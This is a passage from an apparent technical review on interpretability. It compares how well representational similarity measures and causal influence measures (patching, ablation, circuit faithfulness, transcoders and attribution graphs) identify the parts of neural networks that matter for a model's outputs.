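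Causal similarity would also detect the differences in use that the score S missed. If two latents are always active together but push the output in opposite directions, their activation similarity is 1 and their causal similarity is −1. In real language models, J varies between inputs and the factorisation is no longer exact, although a related upper bound still holds.

A similarity for single pairs does not yet compare two whole SAEs, because one latent may correspond to several in the other. Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport, a method for moving one distribution of weight onto another as cheaply as possible. Latent j has weight a_j in the first SAE, and latent k has weight b_k in the second. A plan P says how much of j's weight goes to k. Its rows must add up to the a_j and its columns to the b_k, and the best plan minimises

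total cost = Σ c_jk·P_jk, with c_jk = 2(1 − similarity of j and k).

(In practice they add a small penalty that spreads the weight more evenly and makes the plan easier to compute.)

Suppose a latent in one SAE splits into two in the other, which divide its inputs between them and account for 64% and 36% of its average squared activity. Their activation similarities to the original latent are the square roots of those shares, 0.8 and 0.6. Neither is a perfect match alone, but the plan recovers the split by sending 64% of the original latent's weight to the first and 36% to the second. The cost is still 0.64 × 0.4 + 0.36 × 0.8, or about 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 2. A positive cost can therefore mean that two SAEs divide the same activity differently.

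A match can also cover nearly all of one component's weight but much less of the other's. In SAEs trained on a very small story-writing model, Suvorikova and colleagues found two latents that respond to "mom", "dad" and "my". The plan sent 98.75% of the first latent's weight to the second. This amount was only 54.76% of the second latent's weight, because the second was about 1.8 times as heavy.

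This method weights each latent by its share of the energy, E[h_j²], which measures how strongly the latent is active and ignores its influence on the output. The idle unit in the toy networks has 90% of the energy, so applying the method to them with correlation as the similarity gives a cost of 1.8 between A and B and 0.2 between A and C. That order is wrong for anyone interested in the outputs. Weighting by influence instead gives a cost of 0 between A and B and 2 between A and C.

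An influence-weighted version would replace the energy E[h_j²] with the average squared effect on the output, E‖e_j‖². If the later layers are linear, this equals E[h_j²]·‖Jd_j‖². Energy and influence then give the same weights only if the later layers amplify every latent's direction equally. If they map an active latent's direction to zero, that latent has high energy but no influence.

The study's main experiments also use activation similarity for the costs, so they test how consistently latents respond to inputs. Causal similarity appears only in the theory, and the study's confidence intervals do not cover it. In six comparisons across three language models, the most active latents held half of the total energy and accounted for 16% to 29% of the cost, while the least active held a tenth of the energy and accounted for 28% to 40%. Much of the disagreement between SAEs therefore comes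 from weakly active latents, but the experiments do not show whether those latents matter to the output.

The weights also change with the inputs. In the small story model, the average cost between SAEs was 2.6% higher on stories about families than on stories about animals. About two thirds of that difference came from changes in the weights, and the rest came from changes in which latents were active together. The difference between topics did not appear consistently in the three larger models.

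### Concepts that matter and concepts that don't

*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) compares image classifiers and measures how important each concept is to a model's decision. Its method, RSVC, takes patches of images that either model assigns to a given class and splits each model's activity into ten concepts, such as a blue jay's tail or a sky background. It then tries to predict the strength of each concept in one model from the other model's activity. The correlation between the predicted and actual strengths is the concept's similarity. RSVC calculates the concept's importance separately, by adding up gradients along a path.

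To check RSVC, the team trained two classifiers on bird photographs, some with an added pink square. The square was a clue to a particular species for one classifier but appeared at random for the other. Both reached about 34% accuracy. RSVC found a concept for the square in the first classifier that had almost zero similarity to anything in the second, while two other concepts matched well.

RSVC plots similarity against importance instead of merging them into one score like S. The plot distinguishes many small mismatches from one mismatch in a concept that a model relies on, a difference that an average would blur. In one comparison, a ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell that a vision transformer's activity did not predict well. The transformer's version responded too strongly to weight plates and too weakly to people.

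A replacement test supports weighting by influence. Kondapaneni and colleagues replaced a concept's strengths in one model with the strengths predicted from the other, rebuilt the activity and ran the classifier on it. Poorer predictions changed the output more when the concept was important, while even poor predictions of unimportant concepts didn't change it. These comparisons used the layer just before the classifier, where importance is easiest to measure, and they tested only vision models.

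Features in a language model can look the same by the usual descriptions but differ in influence. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both respond to the word "green" and directly favour green-related words in the output. Both are active when someone asks the model for the colour of grass. Suppressing one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect.

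Of the two features, the one that matters for the grass question connects to later features for naming colours, including one for saying the word "green". The other connects to later features for the hexadecimal codes that web pages use for colours. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing this second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. A single influence weight for either feature would have been wrong on one of the two questions.

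The researchers found these connections by ranking later features with a score called TWERA, which combines the weights linking two features with how often they are active together. To test whether this helps in general, they collected ten groups of three to five similar features. Only one feature in each group changed the answer to a given prompt, and they asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to guess which. A score of 0 means that the right feature always came first, and random guessing gives 0.5. With examples of the text that activates each feature, the score was 0.457. Adding the output words that each feature makes more likely lowered it only to 0.446, whereas adding the later features to the examples lowered it to 0.381. With all three kinds of information, it was 0.355. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, and ten groups are too few to establish how large the gain is. Even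 the best score is closer to random guessing than to 0, so connections can suggest which features to test, but finding the one that changes the answer still requires intervening on them.

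## Do influence and representational measures pick out the same parts?

The large idle unit in the toy networks was designed to dominate every representational measure while having no influence. In trained models, the two kinds of measure could still agree. Several studies have checked whether they do, most of them within a single model. The single-model studies score each layer, attention head or feature by its activity and again by its influence, then see whether both scores favour the same parts. A few studies instead look for parts that match between separately trained models and test whether the outputs depend on them.

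### Layers that change in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning provides a convenient test because the layers of the original and fine-tuned models correspond one to one. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on six data sets, two each for judging sentiment, answering questions and translating English into French. For every layer, they measured the change in attention patterns using the KL divergence between the attention weights before and after fine-tuning, and the change in hidden activity using CKA. They then ran edge attribution patching on each fine-tuned model, kept the 400 connections with the highest scores and summed those scores by layer.

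Hidden activity changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers, in every model and on every task. The layers whose attention changed most were often not the ones with the highest influence, and a few layers held most of the influence. Li and colleagues express this as a normalised entropy,

−Σ p·log p / log L,

where p is a layer's share of the total and L is the number of layers. It is 1 if all layers have equal shares and 0 if one layer has everything. For influence it ranged from 0.40 to 0.74, and it was always lower than for attention change. In a 12-layer model, an even split over about three layers would give 0.40, and an even split over about six would give 0.74.

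Because edge attribution gives only estimates, the team also patched the 400 connections directly. This reduced performance by 79% to 86%, while patching 400 random connections reduced it by 44% to 67%. Edge attribution therefore identifies connections that matter more than most, although the random ones evidently matter a lot too.

The size of the mismatch is unclear, because Li and colleagues call the link between change and influence weak but give no correlation across layers. Their design would also produce some mismatch by itself. The residual stream carries early changes forward, so the last layers can differ most between the models even if they aren't the layers that fine-tuning changed most. Edge attribution measures what the fine-tuned model relies on, not what improved it, so a layer that already did its job before fine-tuning can have high influence and hardly change. Finding the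 changes that improved the model would require putting fine-tuned layers into the original model and measuring how much of the improvement they reproduce.

### Concept heads and function heads

The sharpest difference so far between influence and representational measures is in which attention heads they pick out. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models on seven relations between words, such as antonyms and plurals. Each relation appeared in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. They used 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, or 1,050 in total.

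Each prompt gives examples of a relation, as in "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?". To measure a head's influence, the researchers replaced the examples with unrelated pairs ("house → cold, eagle → small"), inserted the head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer, "dirty", rose. Most heads had almost no influence. For the representational score, they used a form of RSA that compares the head with labels instead of another network. They computed the similarity of the head's outputs for every pair of prompts, then the rank correlation between these similarities and a table with 1 where two prompts share a relation and 0 elsewhere. A head scores highly if its outputs group prompts by relation, whatever the prompts' format.

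Averaged over each layer, the two scores had similar profiles. The individual heads were another matter.

| Model | Heads shared by the two top 20s | Shared by the top 50s | Shared by the top 100s | Expected by chance in the top 100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 12 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 15 | 39 | 12.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1 | 3 | 13 | 2.0 |

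The last column gives the overlap expected by chance, which is 100² divided by the number of heads in the model (5,120 for the two largest). The actual overlap in the top 100 is about three to seven times higher, so the scores are related, but far too loosely for one to replace the other.

Opiełka and colleagues also patched across formats in Llama 3.1 70B, for example by inserting activity from open questions into multiple-choice prompts. In each of the six combinations, the five most influential heads included one to four of the original influential heads and none of the top five by representational score.

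Heads with high representational scores can also change the model's output. The researchers summed the outputs of the most influential heads to make a "function vector", and those of the heads with the highest representational scores to make a "concept vector". They added these vectors to the model's activity on prompts that mixed antonyms with translations into French. Before a vector was added, Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French word for "salty" and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. A function vector taken from open English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, but one taken from multiple-choice prompts mostly raised that of the opening bracket that begins those answers. Concept vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format they came from.

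This shows that later layers can respond to the concept heads' output. It is less clear whether they normally rely on it, because the researchers multiplied the vectors by ten in this model, and concept vectors had very little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation.

### Heads that resemble human brain activity

Neuroscientists often take a match between a network and brain recordings as a sign that the network and the brain compute something in common. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested whether the attention heads that match brain recordings are the ones that do the task. They used EEG recordings of people completing sequences that followed eight patterns. One sequence was AAABAAA, where the answer is B. For each of the 28 pairs of patterns, the team measured how different the average frontal EEG signals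 were. They did the same for the output of every attention head in 17 language models, then computed the rank correlation between each head's differences and the EEG differences. They call this correlation the head's brain score.

Brain scores were almost unrelated to influence as estimated by attribution patching. The rank correlation across heads averaged 0.017 and did not exceed 0.077 in any model. This low correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the order of the heads is largely arbitrary when most of them have close to no influence. In Llama 3.1 70B, even attribution patching and exact patching had a rank correlation of only 0.60, although they agreed on 19 of the top 20 heads.

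The ablations are more convincing. The team removed heads in order of each score and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

| Heads removed in order of | Largest extra loss, in percentage points | Share of heads removed by then |
|---|---|---|
| Influence (patching) | 42.6 | 12.5% |
| Concept score, as in *Causality ≠ Invariance* | 20.7 | 19.5% |
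| Brain score | 12.8 | 24.5% |
| Attention to repeated symbols | 11.2 | 15.5% |
| Attention to the odd symbol out | at most 0.3 | – |

Removing brain-like heads did more damage than removing random ones in 15 of the 17 models, so brain-like heads contribute, but much less than the heads that patching selects. Part of this gap may come from noise, because a correlation over 28 pairs is imprecise. If the brain scores were pure noise, about one head in twenty would still score above 0.3, which is some 250 heads in the largest models. A ranking with many heads that scored high by chance would behave much like a random one. Pinier and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single summary of the EEG signal, and that other electrodes or time windows might pick out different heads.

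The last row of the table does not depend on the EEG scores in the same way. Many brain-like heads attend to the symbol that occurs only once, such as the B in AAABAAA. In all 17 models, the attention of these heads followed the way human gaze shifted between patterns, with an average correlation of 0.37. Most of this agreement came from the five of the eight patterns in which that symbol is also the answer. Yet removing 800 of these heads from Llama 3.1 70B lowered accuracy only from 71.5% to 63.5%, whereas removing 800 random heads typically lowered it to below 50%.

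### Evidence of partial agreement

An older study of SAE latents gave more favourable results. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) compared latents in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small over 10 million tokens. They used four measures of how similarly two latents activate, including ordinary correlation and Jaccard similarity (the number of times both are active divided by the number of times at least one is). They then sampled pairs from ten bands of similarity, ablated the earlier-layer latent in each pair and recorded how much the later one changed.

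The average effect rose with similarity for all four measures, least clearly for Jaccard, but Balcells and colleagues still call the measures weak indicators of influence. Much of the trend could arise because the residual stream passes many directions from one layer to the next almost unchanged. The later latent therefore often reads the same direction as the earlier one, and removing the earlier one removes both. The experiment also measured effects only on the next layer, so a pair could score highly on both similarity and effect without influencing the model's output.

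Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured the output. They used three SAEs trained on one layer of Gemma-2-2B and four tasks in which the prompt sets the rule, such as copying a word that followed an earlier sequence. For each task they selected latents purely by activity, keeping those active on at least 90% of the examples and in nearly all of the prompt families. This left 4 to 78 latents for each combination of task and SAE.

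In all 12 combinations of task and SAE, ablating the whole set of consistently active latents lowered accuracy more than ablating other latents of similar frequency and strength. In one case, removing nine latents cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing matched sets left it at 93.6% on average. In the weakest case, accuracy was 95.7% after removing the set and 98.3% after removing matched ones. Influential latents could therefore be identified by their consistent activity across varied prompts, but not by their amount of activity.

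The same study complicates what "influence" means for such a latent. Hoang and colleagues removed one latent at a time in many contexts and recorded each change in the model's raw output scores as a vector. Their test for a consistent effect is the average cosine between pairs of these vectors:

C = average over i ≠ k of cos(Δᵢ, Δₖ).

If C is close to 1, the latent always pushes the output in the same direction. Only three of the 239 latents selected over the four tasks (some of them more than once) did this. Another 159 fitted none of the team's categories, and nearly all the rest had diffuse effects. This makes sense for copying, since a latent that helps to copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to make different words more likely. But among latents chosen for their part in recalling which country a city is in, only 25 of the 10,632 with enough data had a single direction.

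For influence weighting, this is another reason to measure the size of each effect before averaging. If C is 0.1 and all the effects are equally large, the average of the effect vectors is only about a third as long as each vector (the square root of 0.1). Causal similarity avoids the problem because it compares two latents' effects input by input. The results cover one layer of one fairly small model, and many latents had too few contexts or no clear pattern.

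### Why the measures diverge

The effect of moving a layer's activity in some direction is, to a first approximation, the product of how far the activity moves, how strongly the output responds to that direction, and how well the response lines up with the change being measured. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) uses three factors of this kind to break down the effect on the probability a language model gives to the words for a concept. Of these factors, CKA and RSA depend only on how far activity varies, so activity that varies without affecting the output can raise their scores, as the idle unit in the toy networks does.

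*Fisher-IRG* (2026) separates the part of a representation that the output is sensitive to from the rest. Swapping in activity from an input with a different meaning changed the output more when the swap was made in the sensitive part than in the rest, in all 21 comparisons on language models and all nine on vision models. The direction of this result is not very surprising, because the method chooses the sensitive part by its effect on the output.

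A layer can also hold information that later layers do not use but that still affects the CKA score. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) describes a model comparing magnitudes. Layer 23's geometry best matched the expected pattern, but patching along the magnitude direction there had only 1.22 times the effect of patching along a random direction. At layer 5, where the match was modest, the ratio was 4.07. The effects were small even at layer 5 (2.8 percentage points), and the late-layer geometry may serve some purpose other than the comparison.

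In *Representation Without Control* (2026), a linear readout of a Gemma model's activity could distinguish prompts describing realised outcomes from those describing unrealised ones, but steering along the readout's direction did not control the size of the model's bets. A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the direction that best separates two states may not be the one that later layers use.

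Performance can also drop while the information remains in the model's representations. Pinier and colleagues removed 130 heads that attend to repeated symbols in Llama 3.1 70B, and accuracy fell from 70.5% to 65.0%. A classifier applied to the later concept heads still identified the pattern every time, so a representational comparison of those heads would not have revealed the damage.

Redundancy can hide a part's influence, because another part may compensate when the first is ablated. Balcells and colleagues warn that this may have hidden some effects in their experiment, which ablated one latent at a time. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept heads may be a backup circuit, or that they may detect the relation, which function heads then carry out. Ablating the function heads first, and then both sets together, would help to decide between these explanations.

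The ablations in the brain study hint that concept heads may compensate for one another. These heads rarely stand out when researchers patch them one at a time, but removing many of them lowered performance by up to 20.7 points more than removing random heads. However, by then the team had removed about a fifth of all heads, probably including some influential ones, and the task was different.

Finally, the two measures may capture different properties. The concept score is higher when a head gives similar output across formats, but no single prompt requires this. A head that signals "antonym, in multiple choice" can provide exactly the information required to answer and still score badly. Opiełka and colleagues found three heads in Llama 3.1 70B that were among the ten most influential in every format. Their outputs grouped by relation within multiple-choice prompts, but outputs for the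 same relation were nearly orthogonal between multiple-choice and open questions. So part of the gap between "causal" and "representational" heads comes from using a representational measure that requires invariance across formats, and a score computed within one format would probably have agreed better with influence.

The two measures can also be computed on different inputs. Pinier and colleagues computed brain scores on multiple-choice prompts but estimated influence on open-ended ones. This mismatch could lower the correlation between the two scores, but it cannot explain the ablation results, since ablating the heads chosen on open-ended prompts did the most damage on multiple-choice prompts as well.

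### From one model to two

As with single models, if a part of a network has little influence on an output, its resemblance to a part of another network is poor evidence that the two networks compute that output in the same way. But the correlations found in single models do not carry over to comparisons between models. Resembling an EEG recording is different from resembling another network, so brain scores cannot show whether the heads that match between Llama and Qwen are influential. The trend across neighbouring layers of GPT-2 cannot show this either if it comes from the residual stream, which two separate models do not share.

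The direct evidence on matching parts is mixed. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found that 1% to 5% of neurons have a close counterpart, active on the same inputs, in GPT-2 models trained from other seeds. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) ablated such neurons in five GPT-2 small models by setting them to zero. They counted a neuron as universal if its best correlation with a neuron in another model was more than 0.5 higher than its best correlation after a random rotation of that model's layer. About 5% of neurons qualified, and ablating them changed the output far more than ablating non-universal neurons did, especially in the first layer.

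This evidence suggests that the neurons that match across models are also the ones that matter to the output. But Nandan and colleagues do not report making the two groups equal in size or activity. Taken literally, their account means that removing all the other neurons, about 95% of the total, changed very little, which would be remarkable. A comparison with equally active neurons, like the one Hoang and colleagues used for latents, would be much stronger evidence.

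In attention heads, by contrast, the parts that match less well across runs can be the more influential ones. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained small transformers of 26 designs from different seeds, up to 50 times per design. For each head, they found the head in the same layer of another run with the most similar attention patterns, and averaged that similarity over the runs. In one eight-layer design, the average was close to 1 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. In deeper layers, the heads without good counterparts were more influential than others in the same layer, so a comparison restricted to well-matched heads would leave out some of the most influential ones. Training with a form of weight decay, which penalises large weights, made the heads considerably more stable.

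The two results can both be right, because one matches neurons by their activity and the other matches attention heads by where they attend.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) looks at a whole encoding instead of single components, and reports that 14 language models represented a set of reasoning problems in similar ways. Intervening on the shared encoding in eight of the models changed an average of 5.5% of answers, and between 3% and 7% in each model. This test used problems that at least ten of the 14 models had solved. Most of what the models had in common seems to play little part in producing their answers, at least under this intervention. Removing single attention heads revealed differences between model families that CKA had not detected, although zeroing a whole head is a crude test that disturbs much else.

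Even when two models rely on the same components, they may use them for different purposes. Li and colleagues could check this because their fine-tuned models came from the same base model, so each head in one corresponds to the same head in another. Fine-tuning on one task tended to harm an unlike task more when the two shared a larger number of influential components. Freezing the shared components during fine-tuning reduced this harm in all nine cases they tried, improving results on the other task by 2% to 84%.

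## Does a circuit or replacement model that matches the outputs work the same way?

Researchers often try to explain a model by comparing it with a simplified version of itself. Some disable everything except the circuit for a task. Others replace parts of the model with learned parts that are easier to interpret. Both groups usually accept the simplified version if it preserves the model's outputs.

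A circuit is faithful, in the usual sense, if the model still performs the task when everything outside the circuit is disabled. The term refers to outputs, not mechanism. Hanna and colleagues test faithfulness by running the model on a normal prompt while every connection outside the circuit carries activity from a corrupted prompt, in which a decisive word is different. They then compute

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′),

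where m is the circuit's performance, b is the whole model's performance on normal prompts and b′ is its performance on corrupted ones. On GPT-2 small's indirect-object task, b is 3.80 and b′ is 0.03, so a circuit that scores 3.23 has a faithfulness of 0.85. The team aimed for at least this level with only 1% to 2% of the model's connections.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that seemingly minor changes in how researchers ablate the rest of the model can considerably change a circuit's faithfulness score. Averaging can also hide differences between the circuit and the model. *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics* discusses an older definition of faithfulness, which requires only that the circuit's task performance, such as its average score, be close to the model's. If the model scores 2 on one prompt and 6 on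 another, a circuit that scores 6 and 2 has the same average, so it passes this test without matching the model on either prompt.

### Shared components, different behaviour

Several earlier studies judged circuit-finding methods by how many components they recovered from a circuit that researchers had found by hand. Hanna and colleagues showed that this can be misleading. For two tasks, they took the smallest circuit found by attribution patching that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-found circuit. Its faithfulness was 0% on the indirect-object task and 51% on a task where the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year.

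A circuit can contain most of the right components and still perform badly because one is missing. Suppose ten components form a chain, each passing on what it receives from the one before. A circuit that leaves out one of them still has 90% of the components, but everything after the gap receives corrupted activity, so the circuit's faithfulness is 0. Similarly, on a subject-verb agreement task, attribution patching missed the connection from the input to the first feedforward block, and its circuit performed badly despite a high overlap with the circuit found by exact patching.

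Overlap is also an unreliable guide to whether a model solves two tasks in the same way. The team ran each task's circuit on the other tasks and compared its faithfulness there with the Jaccard similarity of the two circuits' components. The correlation was 0.86, but much of that came from pairs with very low or very high overlap. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a thing's category had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, while the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on categories. Jaccard similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict this difference. The category circuit is much larger, which probably helps it work on other tasks.

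### Weighting the overlap

Hanna and colleagues suggest a comparison that takes account of each connection's importance, and ask researchers to publish importance scores with their circuits. One simple version, given here as an illustration, is

weighted overlap = Σ min(uₑ, vₑ) / Σ max(uₑ, vₑ),

where uₑ and vₑ are the influence of connection e in the two circuits, or 0 if a circuit does not include it. Suppose two circuits share nine connections that each have 5% of the influence, and each circuit also has one connection of its own with 55%. Their unweighted overlap is 9/11, or 0.82, but their weighted overlap is 0.45/1.55, or 0.29.

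Weighting the components by influence does not change the overlap score for the chain of ten. Patching any one of them has the same effect on the output, so they all get the same weight, and the broken circuit still has an overlap of 0.9 with the full one. Someone has to run the circuit to find out that it fails.

The size of a connection's weight can also be used to measure its importance. In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) used it as a baseline for finding circuits in graph neural networks, which pass messages between linked items. They trained one such network to find shortest paths, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. Earlier researchers had proved that a network trained this way must learn the Bellman–Ford algorithm, and had worked out the smallest circuit that implements it. Both attribution patching and ranking connections by weight size recovered that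 circuit, which contains 10 of the network's 18,240 connections.

Weight size is less useful in a network that performs several tasks, because each weight has the same size for every task. Rescaling a ReLU unit also changes the size of its weights without changing the function or the effect of patching each connection. An overlap weighted by parameter size therefore measures something different from an overlap weighted by influence.

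### The same output by another route

A replacement can also reproduce a model's outputs without using the same mechanism. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives an example involving transcoders, which are learned substitutes for a model's feedforward blocks. A transcoder takes a block's input and predicts the block's output using many features, only a few of which are active at once.

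The layer to be replaced computes absolute values:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

When the training inputs were random, the transcoder found almost exactly these features. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly in the training data. With p making up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that contributes

p · ReLU(λ(p·x) − b),

where λ and b are numbers set in training. This feature responds to p and outputs p, which is the right answer because the absolute value of 1 is 1. But the original layer has no feature for p and handles each number separately. The transcoder memorised p because training penalises activity, and one active feature costs less than three.

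A simplified version with three inputs, none of them negative, shows how this can escape notice. The original layer passes each input straight to its own output. The replacement computes the first output as

ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2),

and the other two in the same way, with the inputs exchanged. The last term is the memorised feature, which all three outputs share.

| Input | Original output | Replacement output | Active features, original | Active features, replacement |
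|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | 3 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0) | 2 | 2 |

The two layers agree exactly on (1, 1, 1) and on every input with only one non-zero number. If the test set contains only inputs like these, comparing outputs will not reveal the difference.

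A small change to the input reveals the difference. Lowering x₁ from 1 to 0.9 at (1, 1, 1) changes only the first output of the original layer, but all three outputs of the replacement. The Jacobian is the table of these responses, one for each pair of input and output. Olah added a training penalty for differences between the two Jacobians, which can be estimated with little compute by comparing responses to random small changes. The memorised feature disappeared, although some ordinary features remained slightly distorted.

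Olah presents this result as preliminary and does not expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, where neurons that serve several features at once blur the Jacobian. A transcoder might also satisfy the penalty by learning features with large weights that are barely active.

Cross-layer transcoders have more ways to diverge from the original model's computation, because each feature can write to the feedforward outputs of many later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* used a small model of Boolean logic with a known circuit. The transcoder could replace a circuit of several successive steps with a sum of single steps and still match the original circuit's behaviour. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reports evidence of a similar problem in circuits extracted from transformers with few non-zero weights.

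### How attribution graphs score a replacement

Anthropic's researchers use cross-layer transcoders to trace how a language model arrives at a particular word. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the feedforward blocks of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder for it. The replacement's top prediction matched the original's on about half of the test prompts. They had chosen prompts on which the original was right but not very confident.

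To study a single prompt, researchers hold the attention patterns fixed and add the transcoder's error at each layer back in. The resulting local replacement model has exactly the same outputs as the original model on that prompt. Adding the errors back guarantees this match, so it isn't evidence of a shared mechanism. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that these errors are specific to that prompt, so the outputs may not match on others.

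An attribution graph describes the local replacement model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. Each connection shows how much one node contributes to another. To find a node's influence on the output, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every contribution and scale the contributions into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting table, the influence along paths of every length is

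B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

The strength of a path is the product of its connections, so a path with strengths of 0.5 and 0.4 contributes 0.2.

Two scores measure how much of the graph the error terms account for. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features or tokens, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens through features alone. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) uses the same two scores for features that summarise a whole turn of a conversation.

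In a small graph that illustrates the weighting, the output gets 90% of its input from feature F and 10% from feature G. One of these features gets 10% of its own input from errors and the other gets 90%, with the rest coming from the prompt. The output has a weight of 1, so F has a weight of 0.9 and G has a weight of 0.1.

| | G is mostly unexplained | F is mostly unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained input to the output, F and G | 0, 0.1, 0.9 | 0, 0.9, 0.1 |
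| Unweighted average | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Influence-weighted average | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Completeness score | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Replacement score | 0.82 | 0.18 |

In the left-hand column, for example, the weighted average is (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9)/2 = 0.09. The unweighted average is the same in both columns, even though most of the influence on the output in the right-hand column comes from errors.

The replacement score is stricter than completeness because errors build up along a path. If every node in a chain gets 10% of its input from errors, completeness is 0.9 however long the chain is, but the replacement score is 0.81 after two steps and 0.59 after five. Ameisen and colleagues compared two kinds of transcoder on one prompt. Completeness was 0.80 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 with separate transcoders for each layer, while the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. The buildup of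 errors helps to explain the larger gap in replacement scores, since cross-layer transcoders tend to produce shorter paths.

Shorter paths are easier to read but may be less accurate. When the model had to complete "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from the separate transcoders contained a chain of seven features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in the first layer. If the original model builds up the signal step by step, the cross-layer transcoder's graph represents the mechanism less faithfully, even though it has the better replacement score.

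The scores also depend on which nodes are kept. Removing minor nodes makes a graph readable, but their contributions then count as unexplained. In one example, cutting a graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered completeness from 0.87 to 0.70. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a version of the scores that counts only features a researcher has placed in a group, so its results are not comparable with those for a full graph.

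Neither score measures whether the replacement uses the same mechanism as the original. The toy replacement reproduces (1, 1, 1) without error, so an attribution graph for that input would score perfectly on both measures even though it includes a memorised feature that the original layer lacks. The weights describe influence within the replacement, and only an experiment on the original model can show whether the same influences exist in it.

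### Testing the graph on the original model

Ameisen and colleagues run such experiments by changing a feature's activity in the original model and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, which supports the claim that the paths are separate.

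The experiments keep attention fixed, so if the graph has a direct connection from feature A to feature B, suppressing A will nearly always reduce B, as the graph predicts. The later effects are the informative ones, such as whether the fall in B also reduces a later feature C and the probability of the predicted word.

Across 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the earlier feature. When the team disturbed the local replacement model and the original in the same way, the resulting changes were similar in direction one layer later, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs therefore seem reliable for short stretches of a computation and much less so for long ones. The experiments on named mechanisms are also fairly lenient tests, since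 the researchers usually changed whole groups of features and chose the layer where the effect was largest.

The graphs also hold attention patterns fixed, so they don't show how the model computes them. For example, the model answers B when asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces this answer to a feature that marks the correct option, but it does not show how the model identified that option, because that step depends on attention. A later update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread extends the graphs to attention. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) avoids learned replacements by tracing circuits through the model's own neurons, and reproduces one of the transcoder case studies with similar results.

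### Several explanations for one network

Interventions rule out many wrong explanations, but more than one explanation may remain. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR perfectly. The network is small enough to check every possible circuit.

Many circuits computed XOR on their own without error. A single circuit also allowed several interpretations, which assigned different logical steps to its neurons but all fit the neurons' activity.

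The team then worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that implement it. XOR can be computed in more than one way, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network and checked that the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms they tried passed this test perfectly, and each matched several different sets of neurons.

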